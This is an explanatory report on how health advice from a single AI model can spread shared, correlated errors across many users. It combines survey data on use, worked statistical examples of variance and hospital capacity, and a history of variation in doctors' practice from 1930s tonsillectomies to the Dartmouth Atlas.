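# Health advice from one AI model: consistency and shared errors across a population

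## How many people take health advice from the same AI model?

People now commonly get health advice from artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. They ask about symptoms, test results and medicines, and doctors ask about treatments. A few companies supply most of the models in use, so one model can advise a very large number of people. This could make medical advice more consistent, but it could also spread a single mistake much further than one doctor could.

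In a case from January 2026, people who typed "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" into Google received an AI Overview, a computer-written summary above the search results. The Guardian found that it listed masses of numbers with little context and made no allowance for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared a test result with those numbers and wrongly concluded that they were healthy. The investigation also covered a summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. An expert at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called that advice "completely incorrect", Search Engine Journal reported. Google replied that the vast majority of its summaries are factual and that many of the examples came from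 incomplete screenshots, but it removed the liver summaries.

Suppose a hundred people each ask a different doctor about the same borderline liver test result. Some of the doctors get it wrong, mostly for individual reasons such as tiredness or an old textbook, and each mistake affects only that doctor's patient. If all hundred people type the question into one search engine instead, a wrong answer for one of them is probably a wrong answer for most. This is a *shared error*, a single mistake that reaches many people because they use the same adviser. (An adviser here is any source of health recommendations, such as a doctor, an official guideline or an AI model.) Shared errors are one cause of *correlated errors*, which are errors that occur together more often than they would by chance. Doctors' errors are also correlated to some degree, because doctors attend similar schools and read the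 same guidelines. The extreme case is a *monoculture*, in which all advice of one kind comes from the same model. The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of the same variety.

Similar patients often receive different care from different doctors, hospitals or regions, a pattern known as practice variation. Some of this variation is sensible because patients have different illnesses and preferences. Variation that illness, preferences and the evidence do not explain is called *unwarranted variation*. Ten patients with the same liver result and the same preferences might hear ten different instructions, from "ignore it" to "see a specialist this week", and they cannot all have received the best one. The argument for a single AI adviser is that it could remove much of this unwarranted variation, but everyone would then share whatever mistakes it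 still made.

### What users of one model share

At the most basic level, users share the trained model, a very large set of numbers that the company fixes during training and then copies onto its servers. If the model learns a wrong drug dose in training, every copy will have the same error. Before each conversation, the company also adds instructions that users do not normally see, often called the system prompt. A line in the system prompt about when to recommend the emergency department would affect everyone's advice at once.

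Many tools also search for documents and base their answers on them, so users share the same sources. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors and other clinicians, draws on the medical literature. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) discloses that the American Academy of Family Physicians has an arrangement with the company to bring up articles from the academy's journal in the chatbot's answers. If one of those articles is wrong, the error can appear in the answers given to every doctor whose question touches on it.

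Users also get model updates at the same time. OpenAI gave free users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, a new model in March 2026 and another, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one possible factual problem, as counted by the company's own automatic monitors, fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so it is unclear how many errors remain. The improvement was still remarkably fast, since retraining doctors takes years, but a mistake in an update would spread just as quickly.

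### Why one model does not give one answer

A chatbot writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time. The model computes the probability of every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks at random from the more likely ones. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different wording and, occasionally, different advice.

Whether people saw the wrong numbers after Google's correction also depended on how they worded their search. According to Gizmodo, Google withdrew the liver summaries for two exact searches, the one above and a version with "function" in place of "blood". Android Authority reported that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust pointed out that the search "lft reference range" still brought up the same incorrect summary. Google had corrected the results for particular phrases, although the error affected the whole subject.

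Personal information may be the largest source of difference between answers. In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, so that its answers can take account of a person's medicines and earlier test results. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) also says that free users get GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company calls its strongest model for health, so people using ChatGPT at the same time don't all get advice from the same model.

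One model's errors are correlated across the people who use it but not identical, and the strength of the correlation depends on what causes the mistake. If the model learned the wrong dose of a drug in training, it can give that dose to nearly everyone who asks about the drug. A mistake that appears only when the question contains a certain phrase, or only when the patient's record lists a certain medicine, affects far fewer people.

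### Use by the public

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which counts its own users. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which the company published in January, estimated that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare in a given week, and that more than 40 million people asked every day. OpenAI put the weekly total at 230 million people that month. By July it was more than 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI was still giving the lower number in mid-June, so the two totals do not show when the growth took place. Both totals count people who asked about insurance and healthy habits, and many of the people counted were not seeking medical advice in the narrow sense.

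Surveys of US adults give smaller but better-defined figures. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March, and a second KFF (2026) poll reached 2,480 in May. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* uses a survey from June. The polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports a survey of 8,000 adults, conducted as market research by Rock Health, a venture fund that invests in digital health.

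| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and West Health | October to December 2025 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | Has ever used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
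| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The two surveys from late 2025 overlap in time but differ by seven percentage points, probably because of differences in question wording and recruitment. The evidence for growth is stronger because KFF asked about monthly use at two dates: 17% of adults reported it in June 2024 and 29% in May 2026. Even so, 71% of adults in the later poll used AI for health only occasionally or never. In the March poll, far more people had consulted a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%) in the past year than had asked AI. Some of the people using search engines will have read AI summaries without looking for them, as in the liver case, so the table probably understates how many people receive AI health information.

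The only data on which tools people use comes from market research. Among Rock Health's respondents, 23% had used ChatGPT for health information and 15% had used Google's Gemini, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Among people who use AI for health, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to the research firm EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Those two shares add up to well over 100%, so many of these people use both models, but it is unclear how often they ask both the same question.

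A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, and there is less evidence on how often people do. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice and 12 checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, but the group was small and the survey predates most of the growth in use. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Young adults were the most likely to have asked without following up with a provider, and 21% of all adults under 30 had done so.

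According to Pew, 15% of US adults use AI answers to decide whether to see a doctor. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey had skipped a visit because of information from AI. Gallup put this at 14 million people, which is hard to reconcile with West Health's total of 66 million users, since 14% of that is about 9 million. By either estimate, millions of people skipped an appointment because of an AI answer. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but the survey doesn't show which ones.

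### Use by doctors and other clinicians

The best evidence on clinicians comes from a study of OpenEvidence that Vishal Patel and colleagues published in *JAMA* in October 2026. They examined about 271 million questions from 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is roughly 285 questions per clinician. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most relative to their numbers.

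Patel and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions by purpose. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions and diagnosis for 13.9%. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for doctors in Switzerland, points out that most published tests of such tools deal with diagnosis and exam questions. Less is therefore known about the tools' accuracy on treatment, which doctors ask about more often.

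Doctors also use the tool for subjects they know less well. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field. Emergency medicine had the highest share, partly because emergency doctors treat every kind of patient. This explanation applies less to surgeons, who asked about nonsurgical topics 70% of the time.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company. These ties matter less for a count of questions, which nobody could make without the company's records, but they would be a serious worry in a study of whether the answers were right. Patel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers or any effect on patients.

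OpenEvidence itself claims wider use. It told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used its tool in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters (*Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*). Patel and colleagues counted 556,200 physicians over two and a half years, so the 65% figure fits their count only if the company assumes a total of about 850,000 doctors or fewer, or includes users the study left out. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by the career service Offcall found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). Doctors also use AI less often than these percentages suggest. In a small survey of hospital doctors by Bagla and colleagues (2026), two-thirds used AI, but most respondents used it in under a quarter of their patient encounters.

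No tool yet advises a whole population. The 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week are less than 4% of the world's population, and according to the market-research figures, about a quarter of US adults have ever asked it about their health. US doctors come closer to sharing a single tool, since roughly half of them use one product, or more by the company's count.

### When patient and doctor ask similar models

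Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 59% used AI to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards. The doctor is well placed to catch a mistake, provided that their judgement doesn't come from the same AI model.

Patients who consult both ChatGPT and a doctor may encounter the same company's technology twice. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and other companies build medical software on its models. Margie Albers, a doctor in Miles City, Montana, who appears in OpenAI's January report, uses an Oracle program that relies on OpenAI models to draft visit notes, and uses OpenEvidence to check diagnoses and guidelines. Chatbots from different companies can also make the same mistake. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all treated "bixonimania" as a real condition, although a researcher had made it up to test such systems, according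 to Smithsonian Magazine.

Doctors do not seem to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at almost the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI model or a human specialist. Equal trust is reasonable if the advice is equally good, but it gives the patient no extra protection when the advice is wrong. Citations help only if the doctor opens them, and advice that cites a real source can still misinterpret it.

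In a 2025 study described by Common Sense Family Doctor, however, physicians reviewed OpenEvidence's recommendations for five primary care patients and found that these mostly reinforced the doctors' existing plans. The patients had common conditions, such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, which family doctors treat every day and need little help with. Doctors still supply a separate judgement if they examine the patient and settle on a plan before opening the app. But a surgeon who starts with the app on a question outside surgery may repeat a mistake the patient has already heard from a chatbot.

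## When is one shared error worse than many scattered errors?

One shared error and many scattered errors can affect the same number of people on average. Suppose one million people ask a health question, and each of them has a 2% chance of getting wrong advice. The expected number of people with wrong advice is 20,000, whether they ask a million separate advisers or a single AI model. The difference is in how far the actual number is likely to be from 20,000. With a million independent advisers, it will almost certainly be within a few hundred. With one model that gives everybody the same answer, it will be either zero or a million. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are illustrations and not measurements of any real adviser.)

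Statisticians measure this spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the expected number. If everyone has the same chance of wrong advice, and every pair of people has the same correlation, the variance of the number of people with wrong advice is:

N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of getting wrong advice, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if people are always right or wrong together. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors, and the part inside them is the factor by which correlation multiplies it. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives this kind of formula by adding up the contribution of every pair. The N − 1 term appears because each person belongs to N − 1 pairs.

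The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is a number of people. For a million people and a 2% chance of error, it grows with the correlation as follows:

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected number with wrong advice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | about 140 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | about 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | about 44,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

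A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so even a correlation that nobody could detect in a small survey has a large effect on the total. A correlation of 0.0001 makes the standard deviation ten times larger than it would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is more than twice the expected number of errors. Since the number of people with wrong advice can't fall below zero, it is then typically small but occasionally very large.

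### When only the expected number matters

If each wrong answer does a fixed amount of harm, however many other people also get one, the expected total harm is the expected number of wrong answers times the harm from each, whether or not the errors are correlated. For example, someone who takes a useless supplement on bad advice wastes the same money whether or not their neighbours do too.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) compares two coin tosses that decide whether two people live. In the first, both live on heads and both die on tails. In the second, heads kills one and tails kills the other. In both cases, each person has a 50% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. A utilitarian, who judges policies by total wellbeing, is therefore indifferent between them. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives the same result because it multiplies the expected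 number of deaths by a fixed value per life. On this view, a single model that is wrong 1.9% of the time is better than a million independent advisers who are each wrong 2% of the time, even though the model's errors could all come at once.

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys on whether people think a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, and found more evidence that they don't than that they do. In one survey, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. All these choices were hypothetical, and in some studies the answers changed with the wording. A survey about nuclear accidents did find an aversion to disasters, so the type of risk may matter too.

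Regulators in several European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Some of these limits reflect an aversion to disasters, requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be more than ten times rarer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times worse than losing 200. That seems right, since the survivors would also lose much of what keeps them alive, including hospitals and food supplies. But this argument depends on knock-on effects, which a mistake in medical advice can have at a far smaller scale.

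### Limited hospital and drug supply

Suppose the wrong advice in the first example is to go to hospital, and hospitals can absorb 30,000 extra visits. If the errors are independent, about 20,000 people go. More than 30,000 is practically impossible, because it would be over 70 standard deviations above the mean. If the error is all-or-nothing, there is a 98% chance of no extra visits and a 2% chance of a million, which is 970,000 more than the hospitals can handle. The expected excess is 0.02 × 970,000 = 19,400 visits. Both cases have an expected 20,000 unnecessary visits, but with the shared error nearly all of them are beyond the hospitals' capacity.

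The comparison is less one-sided if the hospitals have little spare capacity. If they could handle only 10,000 extra visits, scattered errors would overload them every time, while the shared error would do so only 2% of the time. The expected number of visits beyond capacity would still be higher with the shared error, at 19,800 compared with 10,000 for scattered errors.

Evidence suggests that deaths rise faster than demand when hospitals fill up. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) modelled US data from July 2020 to July 2021. The model predicted 12,000 additional deaths two weeks after intensive care units reached 75% of capacity nationwide, and 80,000 once they exceeded 100%. Some of these deaths were indirect, because hospitals under strain also cancelled services and some patients stayed away. *Association of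 Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* covered 8,516 COVID-19 patients at US veterans' hospitals. Those in intensive care when demand peaked had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low.

Medicines can run out in the same way. US prescribing of hydroxychloroquine was 80 times higher in March 2020 than a year before, as doctors tried it against COVID-19, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*. This caused a shortage for people with lupus, for whom the drug has clear benefits. *Influence of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Management and on Healthcare Delivery*, a systematic review, found that between 16% and 69% of patients with rheumatic diseases had trouble getting the drug across different studies. The advice to use it against COVID-19 came from more than one adviser, but so many people acted on it at once that it harmed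 patients who had never received it.

A shortage like this can happen even if everyone chooses their adviser sensibly. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes the equivalent problem in banking. A bank lowers its own risk of failure by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together. Similarly, each patient does best to ask the most accurate model, but hospitals might cope better if some patients asked a slightly less accurate one.

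In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) works out when that sacrifice is worthwhile for AI models that recommend fertiliser to farms. If only each farm's own error matters, moving farms away from the best model makes the advice worse. Moving some of them can be worthwhile if the farms' combined error causes further harm, such as pollution, and different models make different mistakes. The size of that further harm is an assumption in Belgaid's model, as it is in the hospital example.

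### Infectious disease

Wrong advice about vaccines can harm people who never received it, and the harm can depend on whether the people who did are clustered together. In *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019) simulated measles in populations of 100,000 people, 95% of whom were protected by a vaccine. When the unprotected people were scattered evenly, one imported case almost never started an outbreak. When the same number were most clustered, so that an unprotected person's closest neighbours were about twice as likely as average to be unprotected, outbreaks followed in 23% of simulations. With only 85% protected, clustering made much less difference, because outbreaks were already likely without it.

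The clustering in these simulations was geographical, but a chatbot's users live all over a country. A chatbot's mistake might still cluster if it appeared only in one language, or only in answers to questions that one community tends to ask.

A mistake that reached the whole country would also do damage by pushing vaccination below the level that prevents epidemics. Truelove and colleagues assumed that a person with measles infects 15 others if nobody is immune, which makes that level about 93%. If coverage is 95% and wrong advice lowers it by one percentage point on average, scattered errors would leave it at 94%, just high enough. A shared error with a 10% chance of lowering coverage by ten points would have the same average effect, but if that drop occurred, coverage would be 85% and each infected person would infect more than two others.

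### The same patients each time

Shared errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose a patient with an unusual condition asks five times about a symptom, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 0.5 whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they come from a single misunderstanding in one model that affects all five answers, the chance is 10%. One false reassurance might delay a diagnosis by a week, while five in a row could delay it by months.

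Critics of algorithmic hiring similarly argue that a candidate rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs is fixed, so sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. This reply is convincing for scarce treatments such as donor organs, but it does not apply to most medical advice, because one patient's wrong diagnosis does not give another patient a right one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. Most medical advice is closer to that case, since an adviser can refer every patient who needs a specialist.

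The usual protection against a wrong answer is a second opinion. Suppose two advisers are each wrong with probability p. The chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p), a special case of a formula that Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give for any two risks. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time and every answer is simply right or wrong, the results are:

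| Correlation between the advisers | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 0% | 10% |

When advisers are independent, most errors show up as disagreements, which the patient can resolve by asking a third person or getting a test. When their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second adviser repeats 64% of the first one's mistakes. When the advisers are identical, the second opinion adds no information, but the patient may well feel more confident after hearing the same answer twice.

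Second opinions can be valuable when they are independent. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' separate diagnoses of online cases. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy increased with group size up to nine. A second AI model is likely to add less than a second physician, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are correlated, especially when the models come from the same developer.

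### Consistent advice that is wrong in the same direction

Some advice is a quantity, such as a drug dose, and can be wrong by a little or a lot. A common measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the recommended dose and the best one. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. The bias is the average error over all patients, which shows whether the advice tends to be too high or too low. The variance measures how much the errors differ from patient to patient, and its square root is the spread.

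Suppose doctors prescribe 2 mg too much on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mg. Their mean squared error is 2² + 10² = 104. An AI model's doses have a standard deviation of only 1 mg. If the model's bias is 9 mg, its mean squared error is 9² + 1² = 82, which is better than the doctors'. If its bias is 11 mg, its mean squared error is 11² + 1² = 122, which is worse. The model is therefore more accurate than the doctors only if the bias shared by all its patients is below about 10.1 mg.

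Harm to a patient may not grow with the square of the error. Suppose instead that the errors follow a bell curve and that a dose does harm only if it is more than 10 mg from the best one. The doctors then harm 33% of their patients. The model harms 16% of its users if its bias is 9 mg and 84% if its bias is 11 mg, so a 2 mg change in bias, which a single update could cause, changes the outcome for most users. If errors above 5 mg already do harm, the model harms practically everyone even with a bias of 9 mg. The doctors harm 62%, because some of their errors are smaller than 5 mg.

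A shared bias does have the advantage of being easy to correct once someone has measured it. A company that knew its model recommended 9 mg too much could subtract 9 mg from every answer. No single correction would work for the doctors, because some prescribe too much and others too little.

An average can also hide a bias. Suppose the model recommends 9 mg too much for older patients and 9 mg too little for the same number of younger ones. Its average error is zero, but its mean squared error is 81, and every older patient still gets too much.

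### Why errors cluster by question

The all-or-nothing case is an extreme, because a model that has learned the wrong dose of one drug harms only the people who ask about that drug, and some questions are very rare. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so the exact advice is unknown, but few people are likely to have asked the same question.

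To calculate the effect of clustering in a simple case, suppose a million people ask 1,000 different questions, with 1,000 people asking each one. The model gives everyone who asks the same question the same answer, and each answer has a separate 2% chance of being wrong. About 20 answers will be wrong, so the expected number of people with wrong advice is again 20,000. The standard deviation is about 4,400, compared with 140 for independent errors and 140,000 in the all-or-nothing case. If every wrong answer sent someone to hospital, the number of visits would exceed 30,000 only about one time in a hundred, and usually not by much.

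However, everyone who asks the same one of those 20 questions gets the same error. The correlation between errors is 1 for two people who ask the same question, but it averages about 0.001 over all pairs of users. The low average matters to a hospital planner concerned with total demand, but it doesn't help a patient who asks the same model twice, because the second answer will repeat any error in the first.

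Chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the correlation between errors within a question is usually below 1. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) defines ρ as the variance of the underlying error rate divided by p(1 − p), which covers this case. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time on the hardest 4% of questions and never on the rest. Its overall error rate, p, is 2%, and the correlation between the errors two people receive when they ask the same question is about 0.49.

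The same correlation would arise among doctors who had never met if each had an even chance of getting those hard questions wrong, so correlated errors do not always come from sharing an adviser. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between AI models, where how much agreement seems excessive depends on how difficult one assumes the questions are. A fair comparison between one model and many doctors would count only the correlation that the model adds.

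Real questions are also much less evenly spread than in the example. During an epidemic, a large part of the population may ask about the same symptom in the same week. If 100,000 of the million users asked the same question and the model got it wrong, that error alone could send all of them to hospital, more than three times the 30,000 that hospitals could absorb. People with the disease would already occupy many of the beds.

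## How much does medical advice vary today, and how much of that is harmful?

The case for a single AI adviser depends partly on how much doctors' advice differs now and how often those differences hurt patients. Researchers have studied variation in medical practice since the 1930s. They usually count treatments instead of advice, because hospitals and insurers record operations and admissions, but few people write down what a doctor told them.

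### Tonsil operations in the 1930s

James Alison Glover, a British government medical officer, published the first well-known study in 1938. He studied tonsillectomy, the surgical removal of the tonsils, which was then extremely common. The number of pupils at English public elementary schools who had the operation doubled from 42,000 in 1919 to 84,000 in 1937, according to *Tonsillectomy and circumcision*.

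Glover compared tonsillectomy rates in different school districts. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) reports that in his data for 1932 to 1936, the highest average rate was about 13 times the lowest. The risk of death with surgery varied eightfold. The children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses, so Glover attributed the differences to medical opinion. He also noticed that boys had more operations than girls, although girls had more tonsillitis.

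Many surgeons at the time believed that infected tonsils could spread disease around the body, and some operated for complaints as minor as bad breath. Dwyer-Hemmings argues in *‘A Wicked Operation’?* (2018) that money and institutions contributed more to the operation's use than this theory did. Doctors often earned a fee for each operation, and school medical inspections, which began in 1908, sent them more children. In 1936 a three-year-old in Brighton died under anaesthetic during a tonsillectomy that a doctor had recommended for a cold and a temperature. Neither the coroner nor the child's father questioned the decision to operate. Doctors' errors were therefore both scattered and correlated, because a child's chance of surgery depended heavily on the district, but surgeons across the country relied on the same theory, which medicine later dropped.

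Differences between districts could still have had some hidden medical cause. A study by the American Child Health Association came closer to testing the doctors themselves. It looked at 1,000 New York schoolchildren aged about 11, and 61% had already had their tonsils out, according to *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*. School doctors examined the rest and recommended surgery for some. In two further rounds, doctors re-examined the children who had been cleared in the round before. By the end, only 65 of the 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor been advised to have it.

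The group fell from about 390 children to 65 in three rounds, so the doctors must have picked out around 45% of the remaining children each time. If they had been detecting real disease, they should have found much less of it in the later rounds. A parent who asked for a second opinion after an all-clear had a nearly even chance of hearing the opposite.

### Vermont and the Dartmouth Atlas

Research on the subject grew quickly in the 1970s, after John Wennberg, a doctor with training in epidemiology, took charge of a federal health programme in northern New England. He expected to find places with too little care. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, divided Vermont into 13 areas by grouping towns whose residents mostly used the same hospital. They combined hospital records, insurance claims and surveys to work out how much care each area's residents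 received.

Vermont was small and largely rural, with a similar population throughout, yet neighbouring communities differed widely in hospital admissions, surgery and spending per person. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Areas with more doctors who provided a service also used more of that service. But areas that spent more did not have lower age-adjusted death rates (Bronner and Goodman, 2022, *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*).

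Wennberg also estimated what these differences cost. According to Dartmouth Medicine, tonsillectomies cost 85 cents per resident in parts of Maine where few children had them and $4.55 per resident where they were popular. The whole country would have spent less than $200 million at the lower rate and nearly $1 billion at the higher rate, in 1975 dollars. Wennberg counted three deaths after the operation, in Vermont between 1969 and 1973 and in Maine in 1973.

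A comparison of Boston and New Haven made it harder to blame poorly trained rural doctors for the variation in care. Both cities had prestigious university hospitals, but in 1984 Wennberg reported that doctors in Boston used twice as many resources on their patients. Most of Boston's extra hospital beds went to patients whom a doctor could reasonably have admitted or sent home. Death rates in the two cities were nearly the same after adjustment for age, sex and race.

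In 1996 Wennberg's group at Dartmouth College published the first Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, which applied the Vermont method to the whole country. The group used claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers nearly all US residents aged 65 and over. They divided the country into 306 regions, each with at least one hospital that performed major heart surgery and neurosurgery. *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that average Medicare spending per patient has ranged from under $7,000 in some regions to nearly $14,000 in others, even after adjustment for local prices. Within one city, Los Angeles, spending on chronically ill patients in their last two years of life varied more than twofold among 48 hospitals.

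### Three kinds of care

A difference in rates of care between two regions does not show which rate is right, or whether either is. *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* (Wennberg, 2005) sorts medical care into three kinds, each with its own test of what the rate should be.

*Effective care* is care whose benefits so clearly outweigh its risks that nearly everyone with the condition should have it. For example, guidelines called for people with diabetes to have an eye examination at least once every two years. In several regions, fewer than half of Medicare patients with diabetes had one in 2001, and even in the best regions only about 75% did. Since the right rate for effective care is close to 100%, unwarranted variation in it is mostly underuse.

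Uniform advice is right for this kind of care. An adviser that told every person with diabetes to have the examination would almost never be wrong. But Wennberg attributes most of the underuse to a lack of systems for finding patients who are due for care and making sure they get it, so the advice might not raise the rate by much. Many of these patients may have received the correct advice and never had an appointment.

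*Preference-sensitive care* covers decisions with more than one reasonable option, whose trade-offs patients weigh differently. A woman with early breast cancer can often choose between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour. Lumpectomy saves the breast, but she may need radiation or chemotherapy and has to live with the risk that the cancer will return there. Variation in this kind of care is unwarranted when the doctor's opinion decides the treatment instead of the patient's. When Wennberg's group asked doctors in Maine why their rates of prostate surgery differed so much, the group found that some doctors operated early to prevent trouble later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms that bothered the patient.

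A uniform recommendation can be wrong for many of these patients. Suppose that 60 of 100 women with early breast cancer would choose lumpectomy if they fully understood both operations, that the other 40 would choose mastectomy, and that all of them do what their doctor recommends. If every doctor recommends lumpectomy, 40 women get an operation they would not have chosen. If doctors recommend lumpectomy to 60 women at random and mastectomy to the rest, 48 women do on average, 24 from each group. The uniform recommendation gives slightly fewer women the wrong operation, but they include every woman who would have chosen mastectomy.

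Doctors who explained both operations and asked each woman what mattered to her could get all 100 decisions right. The lumpectomy rate would then be 60%, the same as when the doctors chose at random, so a region's rate can look perfect while nearly half its patients get the wrong operation. In this kind of care, doctors should give every patient the same explanation and ask the same questions, but their recommendations should still differ from one patient to the next.

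*Supply-sensitive care* consists mostly of doctor visits, tests and hospital stays for people with chronic illnesses. There is often little evidence on how much of this care is best, and the amount people get depends on how many beds and specialists are nearby. Such care accounted for more than half of Medicare spending when Wennberg wrote, and he considered overuse the main problem. In the early 1960s Milton Roemer had already observed that hospital beds tend to fill up, however many there are. An adviser that used the same threshold for admission in Boston and New Haven would remove one source of the difference between them, but somebody would first have to work out the right threshold, and hospitals would still have a reason to fill empty beds.

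### Are the differences due to patients or to doctors?

Critics of the Dartmouth research argue that much of the variation is reasonable. Regions with sicker people should provide more care, patients in some places may want more, and a hospital with excellent heart surgeons has good reason to operate more often. Claims data include diagnoses but little information about how ill patients are or what they want.

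*Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) separated the effects of patients and places by following Medicare patients who moved. Suppose people in one region use an average of $8,000 of care a year and people in another use $12,000. If a patient moves from the first to the second and their own use rises by the full $4,000, the difference comes from the place. If their use stays the same, it comes from the patients. The study attributed 40–50% of the variation to patients and the rest to places, so a typical mover in this example would use about $2,000 to $2,400 more. The method accounts for unrecorded differences between patients, provided they stay the same when the patient moves. It could mislead if, for example, people whose health was about to get worse tended to move to high-use regions.

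The share of variation attributed to patients reflects both their health and their preferences. An earlier version of *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* attributes a significant part of that share to differences in health, which supports the critics' argument that illness explains some of the variation.

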